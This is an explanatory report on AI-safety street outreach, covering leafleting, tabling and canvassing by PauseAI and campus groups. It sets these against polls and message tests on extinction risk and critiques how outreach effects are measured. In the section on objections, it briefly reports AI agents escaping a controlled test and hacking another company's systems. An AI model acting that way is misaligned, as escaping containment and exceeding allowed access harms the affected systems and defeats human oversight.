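# Leafleting, tabling and face-to-face conversations about AI extinction risk

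## What volunteers do with leaflets, tables and conversations

Volunteers hand out leaflets, staff tables and talk to whoever stops on pavements, in parks and on campuses. Their subject is AI extinction risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development, gives its local organisers a sample speech. It makes the usual argument that companies aim to build systems more capable than people, that safety experts do not know how to control such systems, and that human extinction is one possible outcome. *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, Yeni Şafak's report of a march in November 2026, quotes a demonstrator who conceded, "I know this sounds incredibly science fiction." In 2023 a broad group of AI researchers and heads of AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement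 that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people, including some AI researchers, still think the danger is remote.

PauseAI's national groups do much of this work. The alliance has groups in 17 countries, and volunteer applications quadrupled after news in August and September 2026 of AI agents breaking through security systems, according to Guardian figures cited in a Croatian news report, srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, says it has more than 50 local groups in 25 states. Student clubs do similar work at their universities. CAIAC, an AI safety club in New York, had a stall at its club fair in September 2025. Groups from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, also run campus stalls on which AI risk is one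 cause among several.

Volunteers vary considerably in how sure they are that AI could cause human extinction. Laiba Rehman, who appears in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, has leafleted for PauseAI, believes that extinction could come within two years, and has put her astrophysics degree on hold. *Get Involved*, the volunteers' page of the *AI Outreach Playbook*, reassures newcomers in a heading that they don't need to believe in existential risk.

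### A leafleting session

Leafleting means handing printed material to passers-by with little or no conversation. PauseAI calls it flyering, and its *Flyering Guide* gives detailed instructions, including which verb to use. A volunteer starts with at least 100 leaflets. Double-sided colour printing can cost about a dollar a page, so volunteers on a tight budget print on one side. An A-frame sign at the volunteer's feet helps people decide whether to come over. Some will avoid the volunteer after reading it, which saves both of them effort.

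PauseAI prefers public university campuses. They have open areas where soliciting is legal within local rules, they fill up at predictable hours, and people there tend to be curious and have time. PauseAI also lists markets, pavements and parks, each followed by a question mark. Walking a short distance to a busier spot may double the number of leaflets a volunteer gives away, but someone who moves every five minutes will hand out very few. PauseAI suggests staying for at least a couple of hours, partly because beginners need time to get comfortable.

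PauseAI advises volunteers to leave alone anyone who is on the phone or in conversation and, in a wide space, anyone more than about six metres away. If someone walking towards the volunteer is less than five seconds away and makes eye contact, the volunteer holds it until the two are within reach, then holds out a leaflet and asks, "Can I get you a flyer?" PauseAI prefers "get" to "give" because it thinks "get" sounds like a favour. For someone who looks especially kind, it recommends "give", in a softer voice, as if asking permission. These are a practitioner's hunches, and PauseAI offers no counts to support them. It also warns volunteers that more people will refuse a leaflet than accept one, and that most of those who would happily take one will never ask.

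PauseAI suggests short answers for people who stop and ask what the volunteers are doing. The answer it rates highest is that experts are saying things about AI that most of the public hasn't heard yet, and the volunteers are trying to change that. A volunteer can also say that perhaps nobody should build powerful systems before knowing how to control them, or can start with the demand for a global treaty or moratorium on the largest training runs, the computing jobs that produce new AI models. In PauseAI's experience, appeals to authority are persuasive, while mentioning extinction at the very start can put people off. Message tests can check whether opening with extinction has that effect.

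PauseAI advises volunteers to "Aim to inform, not to persuade". It reasons that many people would be worried if they knew what the volunteer knows, and that many others are already worried but don't know what to do about it. The volunteer's job is to find these people. When a passer-by is troubled by some other aspect of AI, such as its effect on her job, PauseAI wants volunteers to accept the worry, invite her in, and let her know that people like her are "more right than they know". That last step still looks like persuasion, because someone who arrives worried about her job and leaves worried about human survival has changed her mind.

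The *AI Outreach Playbook*, a kit for local groups, takes the same restraint further. Its seven "modes" of outreach include spending an hour or two leaving material in places like coffee shops, standing with a sign for 15 to 30 minutes, running a half-day booth at an event, and briefing a city council. The opening in *Get Involved* doesn't mention extinction. The volunteer says "I'm sharing information about AI safety policy", then adds that the topic is nonpartisan and gets little local coverage. The volunteer answers a sceptic with "That's reasonable. I'm not here to convince you", and gives anyone who wants a debate a link to a short overview. Volunteers may not endorse candidates, collect sensitive personal data or improvise statistics. Those who run booths must also file an after-action report, and the questions they bring back are used to improve the messages.

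### Tables

Tabling means staffing a table or stall and inviting people to talk. PauseAI recommends bringing a folding table, chairs, leaflets, a sign and a companion for the slow stretches, and choosing a spot with plenty of foot traffic. It suggests that the sign read "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind."

The banner therefore displays the subject that leafleters should hold back at the start. PauseAI gives no reason for the difference, but it may be that a leafleter approaches nearly everyone within reach and can lose a willing listener with one alarming word, whereas a table needs only the few people in a crowd who find the claim interesting or outrageous enough to walk over. The two methods therefore reach different people. Someone who accepts a challenge to change a stranger's mind probably already has an opinion and some appetite for argument, so the effect of the conversation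 on that person's views is a poor guide to the effect of a leaflet on a commuter's.

When someone stops, the volunteer first asks what they know and think about AI, so that the volunteer can fit the message to their concerns. PauseAI sets no length or script for the rest of the conversation, so it need not resemble deep canvassing, a longer exchange of personal stories that political campaigners use at people's doors. PauseAI also encourages volunteers to film or livestream their conversations, which may reach a much larger audience online but may also change what people are willing to say. The clips that volunteers choose to post are unlikely to be a fair sample of their conversations.

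Campus groups often start by asking visitors to vote. gergo, an organiser who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, described an AI safety table with jars and coloured ping-pong balls. Each visitor dropped a ball in the jar for whichever of three topics seemed most important, then discussed it with a volunteer who had a printed explainer. gergo would have preferred four or five topics, but the table was too small. *Our clubs day tabling went well and wasn't that effective*, an account of a similar stall, gives a plausible reason why voting draws people in: shy people have a small, clear thing to do, so they don't have to start a conversation out of the blue.

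gergo's advice on books shows how such a table turns into a mailing list. The organiser lends them for a few months instead of giving them away, since a loan is a reason to ask for an email address, and the reminder to return the book can carry an invitation to the next event. Even so gergo was unsure that tabling was worth the trouble. The session went down well, but outside the elite Western universities that hold freshers' fairs it was, in gergo's view, probably not the best use of time.

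At a New Zealand university's clubs week in early 2021, EA Wellington ran a stall where visitors voted for a cause by dropping one large piece of pasta into a clear tube cut from a soda bottle. The choices were animal welfare, cancer research, global health and poverty, climate change, AI risk and biorisk. Volunteers called out "Would you like to vote?", asked people about their choice, described the club's weekly discussions, handed out stickers and lollipops, and pointed to a sign-up form on a laptop when the moment seemed right. The organisers had feared that AI risk would put people off, but it attracted computer science students who already knew about it, and nobody else seemed to mind. Climate change and global health each got around five times as many votes as any other option, including AI risk. Over three days the stall collected roughly 310 votes and 80 sign-ups.

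### Four things outreach could achieve

Whether 80 sign-ups is a good result depends on what the stall was for, and the organisations that promote this outreach disagree about its purpose. PauseAI's own guidance varies. It recommends tabling as a way of "convincing people one-on-one", with wider awareness and new members as further benefits, but advises against trying to change minds when flyering. In its manual for local organisers, PauseAI treats both activities chiefly as a way to find volunteers, because a person can talk to "potentially dozens of people in a few hours", and it recommends printing upcoming events on the leaflet. It also acknowledges there that the best volunteers are often friends, classmates and colleagues. An established group can add a specific request, such as a letter to an elected official, with a QR code that leads to instructions. For a demonstration, PauseAI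 suggests leafleting near the site exactly a week earlier at the same hour, since some people pass through a place on a weekly routine. The Centre for Effective Altruism is the clearest about its aim, advising university groups that the main purpose of tabling is to get students to sign up for introductory programmes.

Four different results are tangled together here.

Information is the simplest thing for volunteers to convey. A student can learn that AI researchers signed a statement about extinction and still remember it a week later, though she may not be concerned by it.

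Persuasion means changing what a person believes or supports. For example, someone who thought extinction was impossible might come to think it possible, or someone who opposed a pause might come to favour one.

Salience is how much a person thinks about an issue and weighs it in their choices, whatever their opinion of it. Someone may have agreed for years that AI is dangerous without ever considering it when voting. If a conversation at a market stall leads them to ask their candidates about it, the issue has become more salient to them, but a survey of opinions would not show the change.

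Recruitment means getting someone to join, volunteer or act, and that person often already agrees before the conversation starts. After its club fair, CAIAC wrote about having met "so many wonderfully aligned people", which describes recruitment and very little persuasion. A stall can also persuade people without recruiting them, if they leave convinced but spend no more time on the issue.

### How to tell whether it worked

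A tally of leaflets taken, good conversations and names on a form is worth having, but it cannot show what the outreach changed. EA Wellington's 80 students chose to walk up to a stall during clubs week, when some were presumably looking for a club to join, and nobody knows how many would have found the group anyway. PauseAI's advice makes the problem worse. A volunteer who skips busy people, stands beside a sign that keeps the uninterested away and moves on from conversations that are going nowhere will use the time efficiently, but will mostly count people who were already receptive.

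Random assignment deals with this. In an invented example, researchers have a list of 2,000 students, and a computer randomly picks 1,000 of them. Volunteers talk to each of those 1,000 for five minutes about AI extinction risk and leave the rest alone. Since only chance decided who got a conversation, the two groups should be much alike at the start in politics, temperament and everything else. A month later, the researchers survey all 2,000 on whether they support a pause in AI development. Of the students who had no conversation, 42% say yes, compared with 47% of those who had one.

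The difference between 42% and 47% is 5 percentage points, or 50 extra supporters per 1,000 conversations. A campaigner could also call it a 12% increase. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds more impressive, so it helps to check which one a study reports.

Many surveys use a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Researchers then often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Suppose people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10, and the average is 5.0 among those who had no conversation and 5.5 among those who had one. If the standard deviation is 2.5, d is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who had a conversation is more worried than about 58% of those who did not. That difference is real but too small to notice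 by talking to a few students from each group.

Persistence is how much of an effect remains later. If a conversation initially raises support by 5 percentage points, and a survey three months later finds 44% support among people who had the conversation and 42% among those who didn't, then 2 of the 5 points have lasted. Researchers who survey people only on the day of the conversation can't distinguish a lasting change of opinion from a temporary one.

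Even the 5 points might not reflect real persuasion. One possible cause is attrition, the loss of participants before the final survey. If the conversations persuaded nobody but irritated 100 opponents of a pause so much that they ignored the survey, the 420 supporters in that group would make up 46.7% of 900 replies, which could be mistaken for a success. Another is a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the questioner wants. If 50 students out of 1,000 did this, support would appear to rise from 42% to 47%. The risk is greatest when the volunteer who has just made the case also asks the survey question, as happens at the end of most street conversations. People have less reason to give the answer the campaign wants if the survey arrives weeks later and has no visible connection to it.

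Chance also affects the results, especially in small trials. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 5 percentage points or more, in either direction, about one time in forty. With 100 in each group, the number of leaflets PauseAI recommends for a single outing, it would do so nearly half the time.

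## What AI safety volunteers report from the street

Volunteers' accounts of this outreach are informal. None has a comparison group, and most give no count of the people approached. They are still the most direct evidence of how strangers react when approached about AI on the street, and several volunteers are frank about what went badly.

### Leaflets, petitions and protests

PauseAI's flyering guide encourages beginners with Nathan Metzger's story of his first outing. Metzger describes himself as an introvert with high social anxiety, and the idea of approaching people in the street made him feel physically ill. He ordered the supplies, picked a day and a place, and went alone. For about an hour he didn't feel he knew what he was doing. Then, after some good and some bad encounters, he noticed that he was no longer scared and was having fun. He gives no date or place. He also doesn't say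 how many people took a leaflet or what any of them thought about AI, so his story isn't evidence that the outing changed anyone's mind.

In PauseAI's wider experience, nearly everyone is polite, at least outside places with a reputation for rudeness. Some people say they agree but still don't want the leaflet. Many who stop assume the volunteer knows the subject.

A PauseAI volunteer who runs welcome meetings for new members described what to expect from leafleting in a reply to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The volunteer expects people to dislike leaflets but become much more interested when they hear the subject is AI, because "Everyone hates AI." The volunteer estimates that roughly a quarter to a half will be open to the idea of extinction risk or will have already heard of it. Most of the others won't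 argue, but they won't engage with the idea either, and will pay more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. The volunteer drew on personal experience and reports from other leafleters, and mentioned that some members have done far more leafleting.

The range of a quarter to a half combines people who are open to the idea with people who have only heard of it, and someone can have heard of AI extinction and think it silly. It also seems to cover only people who stayed long enough for the subject to come up. If one passer-by in ten stayed that long, for example, the range would amount to between 2.5% and 5% of all passers-by.

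At a PauseAI US conference in Washington in 2026, a local organiser described running a table with a petition. People saw "AI" on the banner and came over to ask whether the organiser was for or against it. When the answer was something like "anti-AI" or "pro-human", many demanded the petition and signed at once. The story comes second-hand, from someone in the audience, but it fits the LessWrong volunteer's warning that leafleters first meet suspicion from people who think they are promoting AI. People who signed before hearing any argument already agreed with the petition. A table like this is good at finding supporters, but these signatures don't show that it persuades anyone new.

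Protests give a less detailed picture of the same public. When PauseAI demonstrated outside Microsoft in New York in May 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely posted that most passers-by ignored the protest, that everyone he saw engage was supportive, and that the most common objection was that AI doom was inevitable (reproduced in ReadWrite, 2024). In 2026, marchers in San Francisco got honks and cheers from the few people who were out on a Saturday, according to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Drivers who honk have read a placard at most, and observers can't tell which part of it they liked.

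### Interviews and campaign conversations

In the summer of 2026 an AI safety advocate travelled from Chicago to Berkeley by bicycle and train, cycling about 50 miles a day, and interviewed people on the way about AI and the future. The interviewer sometimes argued and sometimes only listened, and did not say how many conversations there were. Almost nobody had a paid AI account or knew how capable the newest systems had become. The interviewer cited the city clerk of Danville, a town of about 900 people, as the upper end of what Iowans know about AI, but one person is weak evidence for a claim about the whole state.

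Most people nevertheless thought AI was already about as capable as a person, or nearly, and readily accepted that it would go far beyond that within 10 or 20 years. When the interviewer asked what they thought would happen next, they usually said it would be pretty scary. Each person had by then agreed to a series of steps the interviewer had laid out, so fear was the natural answer, though it may also be the right one. But someone who reaches a frightening conclusion by following a stranger's questions may drop it within hours, and the interviewer had no way to check.

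When the interviewer asked whether AI might go rogue and kill everyone soon, people tended to say that it sounded possible, but they showed little feeling about it. In a national poll reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), a quarter of voters similarly thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. The interviewer also asked about a world in which machines do everything and a good political system looks after everybody. People could still work, but their work would make no difference and nobody would need them. Most people intensely disliked this idea, and the interviewer, who thought it sounded like quite a good world, judged that most of them found it more upsetting than extinction.

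There is some reason to doubt that ranking, because the interviewer inferred it from how people reacted to two very different questions, and it is easier to picture being alive and useless than everyone being dead. Still, volunteers will probably start a livelier conversation by asking about loss of purpose than by asking about extinction, though the other person may then go home thinking about purpose and hardly at all about survival.

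People the interviewer met on the trip often complained about the water that AI uses. When the interviewer told them that this wasn't a big concern, most found that believable and moved on to another worry. The interviewer concluded that people were using water to express a deeper fear of change. Another explanation is that people accept most of what a confident stranger tells them in conversation. If so, their agreement that extinction "sounds possible" is also weaker evidence of what they believe.

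*101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* has the best numbers of any of these accounts. In 2026, its author and two friends interviewed 101 people face to face in New York and New Jersey, about half at their front doors and half in parks and streets. Around ten of the interviews were in Spanish. Of the 96 people who gave an opinion on superhuman AI, 94 wanted tighter rules or didn't want anyone to develop it. The other 2 thought companies should develop it under current regulations or as fast as possible.

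The interviewers weren't trying to persuade anyone, but their result is a problem for volunteers who are. If 98% of the people willing to talk already want restrictions, a volunteer who finds that someone wants restrictions at the end of a conversation has learned almost nothing about the conversation's effect.

Some answers were also unreliable. One question asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for a politician who supported "limits on developing more powerful AI". People who had just said they hated AI answered "much less likely", apparently because they remembered the last few words and forgot "limits". An earlier version used "controls" instead of "limits", and at least one person thought it meant that politicians would get control of the AIs. A few respondents had never heard of AI, and the interviewer had to explain it using Siri and self-driving cars as examples.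 These people had agreed to stop and answer questions, so a leafleter who has five seconds with a commuter can't assume the commuter has understood the claim.

The most optimistic account, *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, is by a volunteer who worked about five shifts in the spring of 2026 for Alex Bores, who was running in a Democratic congressional primary in New York on a platform that included AI safety. The volunteer had done about 160 hours of canvassing since 2020 and had never seen an issue get this much traction. About 90% of the voters had the full conversation, on the volunteer's subject and terms, and four to eight conversations an hour were persuasive. The volunteer said that others who had joined the campaign out of concern about AI had similar results, despite having less experience.

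A conversation counted as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or left a name and postcode, and the canvasser thought the voter had become at least 15% more likely to choose Bores. The count depends mostly on the second condition, which only the canvasser judged. If the 15% means percentage points, four to eight such conversations an hour would yield at least 0.6 to 1.2 extra votes. Field experiments on canvassing can check this kind of claim.

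Readers of the post questioned whether these voters were talking about extinction at all. The canvasser used lines such as "we could lose control over it" and said that the companies didn't understand their own systems. One commenter replied that most hostility to AI concerns what employers, governments and large companies do with it, and that voters will understand "losing control" that way. The commenter compared the canvasser to UFO enthusiasts who hear astronomers mention "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. The canvasser answered that the aim was shared alarm, and that people can form a political alliance without agreeing on the odds of doom. That approach is a reasonable way to win a primary, but the conversations are weak evidence that voters worry about extinction, because a voter could agree with everything the canvasser said while thinking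 about layoffs.

### Resignation, and what volunteers leave unsaid

In all of these settings, most people decline to engage and few are hostile. The New York interviewer tells newcomers that the worst a stranger in a park will do is say no, though ringing doorbells can be "kind of depressing". Volunteers meet resignation more often than anger. Lovely heard resignation outside Microsoft, and the LessWrong volunteer expects the strongest pushback from people who believe social change is impossible. One man told the New York interviewer that asking whether anyone should develop superhuman AI was like asking whether he wanted the grass to be pink. He said rogue actors would build it even if 99% of people were opposed. When the interviewer replied that a ban would greatly slow the work because it needs so much capital and so many developers, the man called that irrelevant. A couple of other people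 were worried about AI but opposed treaties and the politicians who would limit it, because they didn't trust other countries or politicians.

Someone who says doom is inevitable is already convinced of the risk, so telling them that experts are worried won't help. An example of a treaty that worked might help. PauseAI's suggested lines are mainly for strangers who haven't heard the warnings, so using them on someone like this may only confirm their belief that doom is inevitable.

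The writers also tend to avoid opening with extinction. PauseAI advises against it, and the Bores canvasser thought that telling voters everyone will die soon would only demotivate them. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, an older account, reports that most listeners disliked alarmism and took the speaker less seriously when extinction was the reason given for caring. Academics may be more sensitive to this than people in a shopping street. Because volunteers tend to hold extinction back, the friendly receptions they report may have been for something milder, such as a worry about jobs or a dislike of technology companies.

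### A table that changes nobody's mind

An invented example shows how wrong a volunteer's impression can be. In one afternoon, 1,000 people walk past a table with a banner about the dangers of AI, and 300 of them already think governments should slow AI down. Thirty of the 300 stop to talk, and so do 10 of the other 700. The volunteer makes the case to each of them and finishes by asking whether governments should slow AI down. The 30 who already agreed say yes. Of the other 10, 5 say yes because the volunteer is pleasant and they want to leave, 3 say no, and 2 leave before the question, so the volunteer doesn't record them.

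The tally is 35 yeses out of 38, or 92%, even though nobody's opinion has changed. A volunteer who knows from a poll that 30% of the public holds this view could easily believe that the table had raised support to 92%.

Asking for people's views at the start of the conversation as well would partly fix this, because the volunteer would see that 30 of the people who said yes had agreed from the beginning. But the 5 who said yes out of politeness would now be recorded as converts. Since only 8 sceptics stayed to the end, the volunteer would appear to have persuaded 63% of them.

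The real accounts have the same weaknesses. The New York interviewer suggests approaching "whoever looks like they might be open to chat", and the Bores canvasser was talking to people who had stopped to read a campaign leaflet. The 101 New Yorkers surveyed were the ones willing to answer, and the interviewer acknowledged that people who decline to discuss AI with a stranger may well hold different views about it. Visiting homes before 4pm reached almost nobody of working age, and the team left out apartment buildings. To avoid hinting at the desired answers, the interviewer introduced the survey as being about AI's "impact" rather than its "risks", but suspected that the questions hinted at them anyway. When someone rambled and wouldn't pick an option, the interviewer usually picked the closest one. Most volunteers take far less care, and they want the conversation to have gone well.

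*One year of PauseAI UK*, an organiser's 2026 review, makes a similar inference on a larger scale. It takes conversations with new members as evidence that a rapidly growing share of the population is grappling with the danger. The share may well be growing, but these conversations are poor evidence of it, because new members are people who were already concerned enough to join.

The same organiser expects progress in AI to do more than any campaign to make people worried, and doesn't consider convincing the public to be PauseAI UK's comparative advantage. If that's right, volunteers could also mistake a wider change in opinion for the effect of their own work. The Bores canvasser thought that voters had become more open to the subject within the previous six months. A group that leafleted the same square at the start and end of that period might have found people friendlier the second time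 and wrongly credited its leaflets.

Volunteers' reports can understate the effect of leafleting because they leave out anyone who takes a leaflet without a word and reads it at home. Otherwise, the errors in these reports make the volunteers' work look more effective than it was, so a pleasant afternoon is weak evidence that the work was useful.

### The worry that amateurs put people off

Some people who share the volunteers' fears think that clumsy outreach could do lasting harm. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* makes this case, although Thane, who wrote it, badly wants the general public to hear about AI extinction risk and considers most AI researchers and politicians beyond persuading. Thane argues that the first attempt at persuasion has the best chance because the listener doesn't yet know the subject. If it fails, the listener knows a little more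 and is harder to persuade the next time. So if people first hear about AI extinction from "those crazy fringe protestors", later and better advocates will struggle to convince them.

Thane aimed this mainly at protests and thought leaflets less risky. Bystanders can't tell from a chanting crowd whether thoughtful people and experts support its cause, whereas a leaflet can link to the full argument. Another reply to the post warns that a leafleter who tells workers how fast AI is improving can easily sound like their boss. Many workers have a boss who has bought them an AI subscription, raised their targets and blamed them when the tool didn't deliver.

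*Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism* takes the objection further and cites six experiments in which people gave less support to protest movements that used extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The finding is relevant to groups considering such actions, but offering leaflets on a campus and taking no for an answer is not one of them.

An organiser of PauseAI's protests in San Francisco, which drew 25 to 40 people at the time, called the fear of backfire "baseless" and argued that large protests grow out of small ones. Thane asked why the organiser was so confident, and whether they had looked at the research, run a poll or recorded how bystanders reacted. The organiser conceded that no great dataset exists but stood by the argument. Another commenter knew several talented researchers who had taken up AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the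 goals people intend, because of PauseAI. The volunteer who runs the welcome meetings argued that even unpopular activists can help, because someone who dislikes the methods of the climate group Extinction Rebellion may still be reminded that they care about the climate and join a milder organisation.

That is possible, and so is Thane's story, and neither side had a measurement. Anyone who, like Thane, would have volunteers stay at home bears slightly more of the burden of proof, but only if staying at home means losing some benefit, which depends on whether the outreach works.

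The welcome-meeting volunteer proposed a simple test in which someone puts on a PauseAI T-shirt, hands out leaflets somewhere busy, records results on a clipboard using categories decided beforehand, and publishes them. Another commenter warned in capital letters never to write on the clipboard while people are talking, and a third suggested handing them the clipboard and pen. A volunteer could at least count refusals this way, and could compare two opening lines by alternating between them. The record wouldn't show whether someone who smiled, said "no, thanks" and walked on now thought slightly less of the cause, which is Thane's worry.

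## Surveys and message tests on AI extinction risk

A volunteer who stops ten American adults at random in the autumn of 2026 will probably find that seven are already worried. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and a quarter were not concerned. PauseAI prefers to tell curious passers-by that experts are saying things about AI that most of the public hasn't heard yet, but this is becoming less true. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

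### What passers-by already think

In mid-September the London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it would almost certainly happen, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added the three groups together, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes its summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day." But a "moderate risk" could mean one chance in three to one person and one in a hundred to another, so the 37% who chose the two stronger answers are a safer count of the people who see a serious danger.

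All three polls came within weeks of alarming news. A researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, over the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist still working there, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. Some of the worry may fade as the news does, but much of it existed before. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey for Yahoo News from October 2025, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March.

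Support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered. Given a choice between pausing the development of more advanced models and continuing it, 48% of Public First's respondents chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called slowing down a good thing and 13% a bad thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, because most think the United States has to compete and must move faster than China.

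Between 30% and 48% of Americans agree with PauseAI's call for a halt, depending on the question, and many of the others would accept slower progress. Moving someone from "slow down" to "stop until it's safe" would mean changing their mind, and the 47% in Quinnipiac's poll are a large audience for that.

People who give these answers may not fear the same thing as the volunteer. Quinnipiac also asked which was the greater concern, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A respondent can therefore be very concerned about human survival while picturing a hostile government with a powerful tool. Readers raised much the same doubt about the voters who agreed with the Bores canvasser. Someone who fears a hostile government may want strict rules about who can use AI but see no need to halt its development.

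AI also ranks well down the list of voters' priorities. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026) put it eleventh of sixteen issues. 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to call AI very important, by 54% to 34%.

Pew asked respondents about AI specifically and let them call any number of issues very important, whereas Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology in September 2026, while 30% named the government or poor leadership. Some answers about AI may have been counted under other headings, such as unemployment, but only 1% named unemployment. Gallup's figure probably better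 reflects what passers-by are thinking about before a volunteer speaks to them.

Many people also worry about nearer harms. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Chapman University, which surveys Americans about their fears every year, asked about AI for the first time in April 2026. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that 52% of the 1,221 respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. That fear ranked third, after corrupt officials and a new world war, and damage to the economy from AI ranked seventh. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, provoke the most directly political reaction. In Pew's survey, 61% of voters disliked leaders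 who support building them nearby and 8% liked them. Even among Republican voters, three times as many disliked these leaders as liked them.

All these polls are American, and PauseAI works in many other countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, June 2025) drew on a survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey predates the events of 2026, but it gives some reason to think the low ranking isn't unique to Americans.

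Of 100 passers-by who match the American averages, about 73 would have some concern about AI and human survival, 48 would choose a pause over continued development, and one would name technology as the country's biggest problem. Most would already accept a leaflet's claim that AI could be dangerous, so volunteers have more to gain from raising the issue's salience, explaining how AI could be dangerous without anyone misusing it, or offering people something to do. The 22 who have no view on a pause may also be easier to persuade than the 31 who want development to continue.

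Concern about AI extinction risk is widespread but shallow, and people can hold it without changing their behavior. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles describes reading a warning about human extinction and then, within the hour, asking a chatbot to draft an email. Shallow concern also makes a volunteer's results hard to interpret. Someone who has barely thought about a pause may support one after five minutes with a friendly volunteer, then change their mind after a similar conversation with someone from an AI company.

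### Why some people reject the extinction statement

The best evidence on why some people aren't persuaded is from 2023. After researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, and 31% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorises the reasons they gave.

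The most common reason, which 36% of them gave, was that other things mattered more. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Some of these people might well support action on AI if nobody asked them to rank it alongside nuclear war, so a volunteer who reads the statement aloud may start an unnecessary argument. The younger half of the sample gave this reason more often than the older half (43% to 28%). Respondents also often mentioned climate change, which fits the votes at EA Wellington's stall.

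Among the 31% who disagreed, another 23% (about 7% of everyone surveyed) said that AI would not cause extinction. Some of them worried about other harms, such as governments using AI against their own citizens.

A further 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. One respondent said Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Many seemed to find it obvious that a future danger needs no attention now, which the researchers thought might surprise readers who worry about AI safety. This objection has become weaker since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. A volunteer who hears "not yet" can now cite that incident, whereas in 2023 they could mostly cite only forecasts. Rethink Priorities did not test whether any reply changes minds, and someone could accept that the hack happened and still think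 extinction is a century away.

About 9% said that people would stay in control, often because they thought AI can only do what someone has programmed it to do. One admitted they didn't know much about AI and asked why nobody could turn off the computer. Another 9% mentioned AI's benefits. Campaigners often apologise for sounding like science fiction, but only 3% brought it up.

A prepared speech about expert warnings addresses almost none of these objections. Someone who considers climate change a higher priority needs a different conversation from someone who believes AI can be switched off. This supports PauseAI's advice that volunteers at a table should ask people what they think before making their case.

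### Tests of articles, videos and short texts

Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a message test that Alexia Georgiadis ran at the start of 2023, before the extinction statement existed. The organisation carried out the study because it wants the public to know more about extinction risks. Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online and surveyed them in ten groups of 50. Participants read a news article or watched a video, such as an interview in which Elon Musk warns about AI. Before and after, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

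The study had no comparison group. Everyone answered the same question before and after seeing a warning about AI, so some may have changed their answers to match what they thought the researcher wanted (a demand effect). Georgiadis didn't contact participants later to check whether the change lasted. The summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. If the same share lasted here, the lasting gain would be about 3.4 points, but that is a guess based on other studies.

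Georgiadis also asked participants to rank the events that could cause extinction, and counted a success whenever someone moved AI up the list or added it. On average 40% of participants did so, with a range of 26% to 64% across the articles and videos. This measure has a serious flaw, because it treats anyone who moved AI down as unaffected. If 50 people watched a video that had no effect but filled in the form carelessly, 20 might happen to rank AI higher the second time and 20 might rank it lower. By this measure, the video would have raised the awareness of 40% of its viewers. The estimated probabilities don't have this problem, because decreases pull the average down.

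Videos raised awareness by an average of 4.8 points more than articles did. A leaflet can convey less than either, since it is shorter than a news article and most people look at it for a few seconds. Printing a link to a video on the leaflet might help if people follow it.

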